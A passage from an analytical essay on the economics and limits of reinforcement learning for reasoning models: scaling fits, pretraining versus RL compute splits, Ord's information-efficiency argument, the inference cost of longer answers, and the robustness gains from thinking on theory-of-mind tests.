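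The number of rollouts per problem also affects where a run levels off. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts. With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly and then stalled. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, up to a limit. On their easier problems, with 32 problems per step, 512 rollouts per problem did best at the highest budgets, and 2,048 did no better.

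Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem. But they held the total batch size constant, so more rollouts meant fewer problems, and they tested a much narrower range. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that some runs level off because of their settings, before the model has learned all it can from the problems.

### How well the curves predict

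Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The fits therefore provide little evidence about programming, planning or any other domain, and they may not hold even for other mathematics tests. In the 100,000-hour run, scores on the AIME improved along with those on the held-out problems. In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, and further compute raised only the held-out score.

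Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, put the curves to a harder test. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on mathematics problems alone and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted the S-shaped curve to benchmark scores from the first 200 steps and then continued to step 350, by which time the runs had used nearly twice as much compute. They also fitted a simpler, log-linear curve:

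$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Under this curve every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. That cannot continue forever, since scores stop at 100%, but a short stretch of an S-shaped curve is close to a straight line. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable.

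They diverged afterwards, and neither was better in every case. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The mixed run began to level off, so the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were accurate for mathematics benchmarks and for the average of all benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning. An average can be predictable even when the individual scores are not, because some of the errors cancel.

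In the log-linear fits for the mathematics-only run, each doubling of GPU-hours added about 3.9 points on the 2024 AIME and 1.9 on MATH500, an easier mathematics test. It added 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 3.2 on ACPBench, a planning test. Including programming problems raised the gain per doubling to only 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench, but to 6.6 on the AIME. These rates apply only to the range of compute the researchers fitted.

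The fitted ceilings are even less trustworthy. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, fitting an S-shaped curve to the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had reached 36.7% by step 200, so the remaining gain was almost 12 points under the first fit and just over one point under the second. For the mathematics-only run, the GPU-hour fit on LiveCodeBench put the ceiling at 100% and the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, although the run used only a few thousand. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn that such values describe the shape of the observed curve and do not establish its long-run limit.

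Khatri and colleagues have better grounds for the ceilings they estimate, because their longest run continued until the curve had nearly flattened. But they too mostly tested their predictions by doubling the compute. Neither study supports a forecast for a further tenfold increase in compute.

### More pretraining or more reinforcement learning?

A developer with more compute can also use it to train a better base model. Comparing the two options fairly requires many pretraining runs, each followed by reinforcement learning, which would be extremely expensive for large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison affordable by using chess.

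They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, in which four tokens represent each move. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, as a kind of reasoning trace. For RLVR, they used puzzles with a single correct line of play. The model received a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise.

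For four of the model sizes, the researchers ran RLVR from checkpoints taken at different points in pretraining and recorded the best result for each total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to devote to RLVR rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at the largest. A weakly pretrained model gained too little from RLVR to make up for its poor start. As pretraining continued, the returns from more pretraining diminished and RLVR became the better use of additional compute.

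This applies to pass@1; RLVR improved pass@16 much less. The smallest of the four models improved quickly at first and then slowly, while the larger ones hardly improved and sometimes became slightly worse. More pretraining often raised pass@16 further than the same amount of RLVR compute, although RLVR did bring out some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. A developer who can check many candidate answers automatically would therefore have reason to spend more on pretraining than one whose users see only a single answer.

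Shen and colleagues summarised the pass@1 results in a formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute for RLVR. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of RLVR compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RLVR compute. The formula is log-linear because most of the runs were too short to show where the score would level off.

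The formula includes both pretraining loss and the number of pretraining tokens. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RLVR, and at the largest reference budget, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RLVR. Better pretraining therefore makes each unit of RLVR compute more productive, so the two stages are partly complements. The estimated best share of compute for RLVR rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

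They then checked whether the pattern extended to language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints. Each checkpoint went through the same SFT on worked solutions, then RLVR on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, the checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher scores, and those that had seen more tokens improved faster. This supports the idea that pretraining makes RLVR more productive. It does not show that the best split for mathematics resembles the one for chess, because they used only one model size and fitted the level and rate of improvement, not an optimal split.

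The chess percentages shouldn't be applied to a commercial model, because a chess model's pretraining serves only chess, while a language model's pretraining also supports translation, factual recall and everything else users ask for. The low RLVR share of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, about 0.5% of pretraining FLOPs by the estimate in the previous section, therefore doesn't prove that its developer underinvested in RLVR. The chess percentages are also shares of FLOPs, not of money. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs 2.5 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, 32% of the compute accounts for 54% of the spending. A developer with a fixed dollar budget should then choose a smaller RLVR share than the FLOP results suggest.

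### A stage in between

Many developers now add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower, better-chosen set of texts. It competes with RLVR more directly than general pretraining does, because both can use the same kinds of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) compared the two methods at equal compute. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations, then divided further compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They counted each rollout token as using 5/3 as much compute as a mid-training token. The counting rule in the previous section gives the same ratio if a reference copy of the model also processes each rollout.

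The best split between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on how hard the test problems were. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, the model had the highest pass@1 when reinforcement learning took 20% of the budget. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than anything in its training, it did better when reinforcement learning took 80%. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. So reinforcement learning contributed most where the model had to go beyond its examples, but it needed some examples to build on. The researchers could also easily generate unlimited correct worked solutions for mid-training, which is often not possible elsewhere.

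As in the chess study, RLVR works better here after good preparation. This result also gives a reason to spend more on RLVR when the target tasks are harder than the available examples, a case the chess results do not test directly. That reason is relevant to robustness, though longer arithmetic problems are only mildly novel.

Developers need not finish one stage before starting the next. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's own correct rollouts as further text to imitate, and gives each success more weight when successes are rare. The same training rule then works for pretraining text, worked examples and rollouts, and a developer can mix them in any proportion. Song and colleagues compared this approach with separate stages by training a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles, counting all compute from pretraining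 onwards.

Mixing was more accurate than separate stages at the smallest and largest budgets, but less accurate in between. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixing was the most accurate at almost every budget. The researchers did not derive a rule for predicting the best mixture, and their largest model had only 0.76 billion parameters, so the result offers little guidance yet for commercial training. It does show that a stage's immediate effect on accuracy can be a poor measure of how much it helps later training. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained in separate stages was more accurate on the basic puzzles than any of the mixed versions, but the best mixed versions overtook it afterwards.

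### How much can a model learn from one reward?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI risk, has a more general reason to doubt that reinforcement learning is a good use of compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he argues that it gives a model very little information for the work involved. Information is measured in bits; one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

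In pretraining, every token provides a new target. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned much about language can partly predict the next token, so Ord estimates that it gains at most about 3 bits from each one for most of pretraining. In RLVR, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

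$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08.

A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining. A long task with tools might take a million tokens, which would make it about 3 million times less. In summary, Ord puts the loss of efficiency at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. The loss grows as developers train models on longer tasks, where they now want progress.

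The arithmetic is sound, but it gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn. Ord points out that a model may not absorb all the available information, and that some information is worth much more than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use, whereas knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, while pretraining, at 3 bits per token, could have supplied about 44 trillion bits. Yet the model's AIME score rose about fivefold over those rollouts. A small amount of information can have a large effect if the base model already has most of the necessary skills and only needs to learn when to use them.

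Developers can also give a model more than one bit of information per rollout. Ord accepts that scoring partial success would help, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored partial success on programming problems by rewarding the share of ten tests that a program passed. This score has eleven possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits. Zhang and colleagues went further and rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. This raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems harder than those in training. The gain is useful, but it hardly suggests that a lack of information had been holding the model back by a factor of thousands. The method also required the correct steps for every problem, which are available for few real tasks.

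Khatri and colleagues' experiments on rollout length partly support Ord. Longer rollouts slowed learning but let the model reach a level it could not have reached with shorter ones.

Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning succeeds by building deep ability in a narrow area. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than any human at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind. Ord therefore expects later gains to stay closer to the tasks that developers choose to train on, with fewer unplanned abilities. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, the LiveCodeBench score improved slowly, which is consistent with this hypothesis. However, the planning score rose almost as fast as the AIME score, which is inconsistent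 with it.

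## How much of the gain comes from longer answers, and what do they cost?

A developer pays for reinforcement learning once and can spread the cost over every answer the model gives, but long reasoning traces add a cost to each answer. If most of the improvement came from the training itself, the developer of a popular model would soon recoup the training cost. If it came mainly from longer answers, the cost of producing them would grow with use and could far exceed the cost of training.

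### Splitting the gain in two

Ord tried to separate the two contributions using data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The reasoning model is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ord and Epoch AI both assume that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6. According to Anthropic's later figures, the two models have almost the same pretraining loss, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it.

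Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run under several token limits, so Ord could plot its accuracy against the length of its answers. The points lay close to a straight line when length was on a logarithmic scale. He extended the line back to the length of the base model's answers. The gap there between the line and the base model's actual score is the gain from training at equal answer length. He attributed the rest of the gain, which came from moving up the line, to longer answers.

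| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard school mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5 the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's.

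Epoch AI had split the gain from the same models roughly evenly between training and longer answers. It credited training with whatever Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with its thinking mode off, but even in that mode the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. It also measured the gain differently, as the extra pretraining compute the older model would have needed to reach the same score. Ord's correction for length seems right to me in principle, but it uses a straight line, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%, and the base model scored close to 0% on the practice AIME. He reports that training still accounts for the smaller share of the gain when he uses S-shaped curves.

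Longer answers without the training would probably not have given Anthropic the 28 points, because a model that has not been trained to reason makes poor use of extra tokens. GPT-4o, for instance, gained only four points on the AIME from a vote among 64 attempts. Training made the extra length useful, but a user who does not pay for it gets only the gain at equal length.

Training can also make answers shorter. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested three small open models before and after RLVR, under many limits on answer length. They capped the length of rollouts during training, and a rollout that reached the cap without an answer received no reward. After training under a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 points higher on the AIME than it had before training when both versions were tested with a 4,000-token limit, but 30.2 points lower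 when the limit was 64,000. Training had shortened its average answer at the 64,000-token limit from about 27,000 tokens to 5,000.

The starting model could already reason at length, so this comparison differs from Ord's. Some of the gain also came from finishing in time, because the starting model reached the 4,000-token limit on every AIME problem before it finished. Forcing it to answer at the limit recovered 8.9 points, well short of 34.8, so the training had condensed the reasoning as well.

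On other tests, shortening the answers reduced accuracy only slightly. With a cap of 8,000 tokens in training and 64,000 in testing, the model scored 2.2 points lower on GPQA Diamond, while its answers shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On LiveCodeBench it scored 1.0 point lower, and its answers shrank from 38,320 tokens to 8,310. A developer serving questions like these would save money on every answer. But a developer who tested only near the training cap would miss the drop in accuracy on problems that need long reasoning.

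### Training compute against answer compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare the gains from longer answers with the gains from more training. Using roughly a hundred times more compute per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while roughly a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added about half as many points, so going from 20% to 80% through training would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

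Ord's figure is best treated as an order of magnitude, because it is sensitive to values read from a chart. Taken literally, the reading of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, which implies a factor of about 7,400.

He also checked the rule against finished models. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. This fits the rule, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens. That fits the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much it had.

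Scaling up reinforcement learning yields a poor return, but it was inexpensive at first because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, while getting the same improvement from longer answers would triple the cost of serving every user. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, however, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI as a sign that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. He concluded that after perhaps one or two more jumps, most further gains from this kind of scaling would have to come from longer answers.

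Even past that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can pay for itself if enough people use the model. Suppose pretraining and reinforcement learning have each cost one unit. Ten times as much reinforcement learning costs 9 more units. Tripling the length of answers instead costs $2D$, where $D$ is the cost of all the answers the model will give at their present length. The extra training is cheaper when $D$ exceeds 4.5 units, or 2.25 times the training bill so far. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a widely used model might exceed that threshold. The next tenfold increase costs 90 units and requires $D$ to exceed 45, which supports his broader point that the cheap phase ends quickly.

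In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), a commenter who appears to be Ord expects any appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. The commenter adds that scores on a benchmark that doesn't account for cost could keep rising while each answer became more expensive.

### Will the cost last?

The fullest reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published that same month, which accepts much of the argument. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough tokens, more answer compute often does seem a better use of resources than more reinforcement learning. Training also lets models solve tasks that no amount of answer compute would have solved before, but largely by making longer outputs productive, so the user still pays for those outputs. Epoch AI suspects that Ord even understates the returns to answer compute, because he mostly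 leaves out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best.

It disagrees with Ord about how long the burden lasts. His related work on cost covered models that were the best available at release, and the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly after that. Developers train smaller models on the traces of larger ones and generate tokens more efficiently, and new chips lower the cost of each operation. Developers can also teach models to be brief, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

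Epoch AI's example comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

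The 10,000-fold estimate is also open to doubt. The original o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis, although Ord found a later version with relative values. The slopes come from a handful of points, and better algorithms can change them. In one smaller-scale study of reinforcement learning, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to economise in 2024, when reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs. Epoch AI expects that better tasks and algorithms have since improved the returns, but it has no newer curve from a leading laboratory to prove it. Anthropic thinks much of its recent progress came from better algorithms, which is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation.

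Epoch AI also concedes that below some size a model may be too small for general work with tools, however good the model it was distilled from. Distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may overstate how much users gain on unfamiliar tasks. I think this last point is the most serious weakness in the reply for anyone paying for robustness.

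*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines Epoch AI's benchmark results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, so the bill for a firm with a fixed task fell sharply. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose three- to eighteenfold a year, so a firm that always wanted the best model paid more each year.

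How much of the progress comes from rising spending depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant. Holding the price constant made much less difference on the practice AIME, where a model costing $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. Ord traced 92% of one model's gain on this same test to longer answers. Longer answers can therefore account for nearly all of a gain when it first appears, and later models can still reach the same score for much less money.

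Costs may also rise because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* proposes comparing the cost of the model's work with what a person would charge for the same task. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, it is still as economical relative to the person. The essay's author suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the charts use invented data, so the essay clarifies what to measure without providing measurements.

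Another objection is that spending on long traces can be partly an investment in training, because developers can use the correct traces to train a successor that reaches the answer more directly. DeepSeek-AI already does something similar with its specialist models.

Teaching a model to be brief in this way is difficult, however. Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on its own correct solutions that had finished within 4,000 tokens. This did not improve its AIME score at limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. They then trained it on longer solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens, keeping only those from which the model could still give the right answer. That raised the score at 8,000 tokens from 9.2% to 18.5%, but lowered it at 64,000 from 78.8% to 40.4%. A stronger teacher or a larger student might do better.

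### Thinking on and off

Many commercial models let the user switch off the long reasoning trace, so researchers can measure directly what it adds. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) ran six models with and without the trace on 100 multiple-choice questions from actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. The trace raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Most models gained between one and four points, but Claude Opus 4.6 went from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points.

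With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points between two modes could easily be chance. The instructions also required each model to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so it had no room for working when thinking was off. Letting it write a few lines might have closed part of the gap. But the multiple-choice format may also have hidden some of the benefit of reasoning. On separate open-ended questions, Schmidt found that the strongest reasoning models scored about 85% and good models without reasoning about 70%, although these were different models, not the same models with thinking on and off.

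Switching thinking mode on or off tests the effect of the mode, not of the reasoning-oriented training, because the same trained parameters produce both answers. The comparison resembles the third column of the table above and gives no information about the second. The "off" setting also doesn't always turn reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) points out that Gemini 3 Flash still does a little reasoning at its lowest setting, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer that setting.

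In other studies, the benefit ranges from large to negative. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical observations into five classes, thinking added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predict how individual people answered a survey, thinking changed accuracy by at most two points and substantially increased running time, though two models' predictions correlated somewhat better with the real answers.

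Thinking lowered scores on some of the simple letter-by-letter tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026). Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. The paper's explanation is that thinking adds little when a model can already do such a task, and may lead it to garble the format of its answer.

### When is a longer answer worth the money?

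Whether a gain of this size is worth buying depends on what a correct answer is worth. Let $T$ be the cost of the reasoning-oriented training and $Q$ the number of answers over which the developer spreads it. An ordinary answer costs $c$ and a reasoned one costs $mc$. Accuracy rises by $d$, and a correct answer is worth $V$ more than a wrong one. Each reasoned answer then costs an extra $T/Q + (m-1)c$ and brings in an extra $dV$ on average, so the expense is justified when

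$$\frac{T}{Q} + (m-1)c < dV$$

The training cost per answer falls as the model is used more. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero cost $200,000, or 0.2 cents per answer over 100 million answers. If we multiply that by ten to allow for research and failed runs, it comes to 2 cents per answer, which is more than many short answers cost to generate. Over 10 billion answers, the same $2 million comes to 0.02 cents per answer.

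Someone deciding whether to switch thinking on can ignore the training term, because the developer has paid for the training either way. The rule becomes $V > (m-1)c/d$. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the actuarial questions, $m$ is 4.7 and $d$ is 0.13, so a correct answer must be worth about 28 times the cost of an answer without thinking. For the average pair, $m$ is 2.5 and $d$ is 0.035, so the threshold is about 43 times. Thinking was therefore better value for Opus 4.6 on these questions than for the average pair, even though its extra cost was the highest of any pair.

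Both thresholds are small sums of money. The most expensive of the models that scored 98% cost a little over $1.50 for all 100 questions. If that was Claude Opus 4.6, which had by far the highest token prices of the four, an ordinary answer cost about a third of a cent, and the threshold was about 9 cents. Few employers would value a correct actuarial calculation at less than that. Someone labelling millions of customer messages might well value each correct label at less. With a gain of only one or two points, the threshold would rise to several hundred times $c$ at the same cost multiple.

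But thinking mode also has to beat other models. Schmidt found that GPT-5 mini reached the same 98% for about nine cents per 100 questions, and the open gpt-oss-120b scored 97% for a fraction of a cent. He lists both as standard models, but *HRBench* (2026) treats the smaller gpt-oss-20B as a hybrid reasoning model with low, medium and high effort. The results are therefore better evidence that reasoning has become cheap than that cheap models do well without it.

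### Letting the effort vary

The best way to save money is to have the model think only on questions where it helps. The average gain also doesn't show how few those questions may be. Suppose the whole average gain of 3.5 points came from a fifth of the questions, and the model could tell which they were. Thinking only on those would add an average of $0.3c$ per question across the full set, instead of $1.5c$, and the threshold would fall from 43 to about 9 times the cost of an ordinary answer.

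Developers have begun by letting customers choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with low, medium and high effort settings, when business customers were worried about their AI bills, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the setting is part of the model's input, and that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. In the guide's example, high effort uses about seven times as many tokens on the same prompt.

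A model's highest settings can be poor value. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, measured Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings. The highest used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest, and scores on the firm's composite index ranged from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. If one index point meant one more success in every hundred tasks, the extra $1.04 per task would be worth paying only when a success was worth more than $104.

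Researchers are also training models to choose how long to think. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with a token that selected no, short or long thinking. The reward during GRPO favored each mode at a different response length. On MATH500, average length fell by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model was more accurate in the brief modes than in the long one, which suggests that it had learned to use them for easier problems. By the break-even rule, the saving is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth less than about 142,000 tokens, or 14 cents at $1 per million tokens.

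*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) shows the same trade-off on MATH500 with another small model. With a cautious threshold, 438 of the 500 problems went to long reasoning and accuracy was 83.8%. With a looser one, 345 did and accuracy was 82.2%, which means 93 fewer long answers and eight fewer correct answers. The long answers also varied greatly in length, and a few problems used a disproportionate share of the tokens, so the number of tokens saved depends heavily on which problems skip long reasoning.

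Crude methods of shortening reasoning do the most damage on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, *When2Think* (2026) found that an earlier method for shortening traces, LC-R1, lowered accuracy by 10 points. Its own method, which adjusts the amount of reasoning to the problem, used 27.9% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%. The exam has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to three problems. The saving in tokens is easier to believe than the gain in accuracy, and it comes from mathematics, where a checker could be used during training to identify which quick answers were correct.

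## Do reasoning models hold up better when a task is altered or new?

Most of the gains described so far were measured on standard benchmarks, whose questions are clearly worded and complete. Users ask questions that are badly phrased, leave things out or are unlike anything in the training data. If training models to reason makes them more dependable on such questions, it could be worth its cost even where it barely raises benchmark scores.

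### Stories about what other people believe

The clearest claim that reasoning improves robustness concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists test it with short stories such as the Sally-Anne test, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it. To pass, a model must predict that the first character will look in the original place. In 2023, GPT-3 could pass tests of this kind but failed after small changes to the stories.

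De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave several such tests to four reasoning models, then retested Claude with its thinking turned off. They also wrote new stories based on the changes that GPT-3 had failed on, so that no model could have seen them in training. A model got full marks if both its answer and its explanation were right, and half marks if the explanation was nearly right or if the model corrected itself when asked why.

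| Test | Claude with thinking | Claude without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne stories | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strange Stories (lies, jokes, sarcasm, bluffs) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Imposing Memory (beliefs about beliefs, and recall of facts) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Altered stories | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Thinking made little or no difference on the established tests and a large difference on the altered stories. In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box.

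That exchange is typical of the gap between the two modes. The whole difference in score comes from six questions on which Claude got half marks without thinking and full marks with it. Without thinking, it could often get near the right answer but did not reliably reach it at the first attempt. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust at finding solutions, and that this explains the gain better than a new form of reasoning would.

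Nearly every model failed on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag and leaves, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In both cases Adu will see the flower as soon as he comes back. All the models predicted that he would look in the old place, except that GPT-5 earned half marks on the aquarium story. Claude's reasoning summary described the second story as a "classic false belief task".

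De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene, which language models cannot easily do. A simpler explanation is that the models matched the stories to a famous test and gave its usual answer. The results fit either account. The models did well on another story about a transparent box, but that story states outright that the contents are visible. Thinking did not help Claude with either of the two stories, although altered versions of familiar problems are where a robust reasoner should do better.

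The altered test also had only 14 questions about seven stories, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably. Like the earlier comparisons of thinking on and off, it measures the effect of turning thinking on, not of the training.

De Haan and colleagues looked for support in another team's benchmark results, which cover more questions but are less consistent. FANToM tests models on conversations in which some characters miss part of what is said, and a model gets credit only if it answers a whole set of questions correctly. On the strictest measure, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, scored 44% and 38%, while GPT-4o scored 11%. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never scored above 2%.

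On another benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, o3-mini scored 64% overall at both low and high reasoning effort. At high effort, its score on questions about mistaken characters rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on questions about characters who were right fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. More thinking apparently made it more likely to assume that a character was mistaken, the same error as in the flower stories. The full o1 model did not follow this pattern, and its score on characters who were right rose from 37% to 49% with more effort.

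*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a broader comparison, paired reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series and found no general advantage for reasoning. The reasoning models did better on one theory-of-mind benchmark, ToMBench, but did worse in every pairing on ToMATO and in most on HiToM. Reasoning can therefore make a model more robust on some altered stories without making it better at understanding people in general.

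### Errors in the model's own working

A model that reasons at length has more opportunities to make a mistake, so it needs a way to recover. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, tested models' ability to recover by disturbing their working in three ways as they solved problems from AIME, MATH and LiveBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, lost substantial accuracy each time. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces lost much less, and inserting the word "not" at random places in its working barely affected its accuracy. The paper describes the second model as a distilled version of the first, so the training on R1's traces would be the main difference between them.

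Zhao and colleagues attribute this resilience to backtracking, which means going back over earlier steps and trying again. In DeepSeek-R1's responses, they found that the vast majority of backtracking served no purpose. They argue that models learn to check often instead of selectively because they cannot easily detect their own errors. The backtracking that makes a model more resilient therefore also makes its answers longer, and the user pays for the unnecessary checks as well as the useful ones.

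Reasoning models also recover better from their own errors, but only on some kinds of task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with instruct models, which developers train to follow instructions without a long reasoning trace. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruct models recovered more often and were more accurate overall. The thinking models did better on four of the six benchmarks.

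Models that have learned to backtrack also don't always do so when a problem calls for it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on arithmetic with counterfactual premises. By default, the models mostly worked straight through without backtracking. Making them begin with a word such as "Okay" led them to backtrack and improved performance by up to 60%. On factual questions about capital cities, however, backtracking made the results worse.

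### Rewritten mathematics problems

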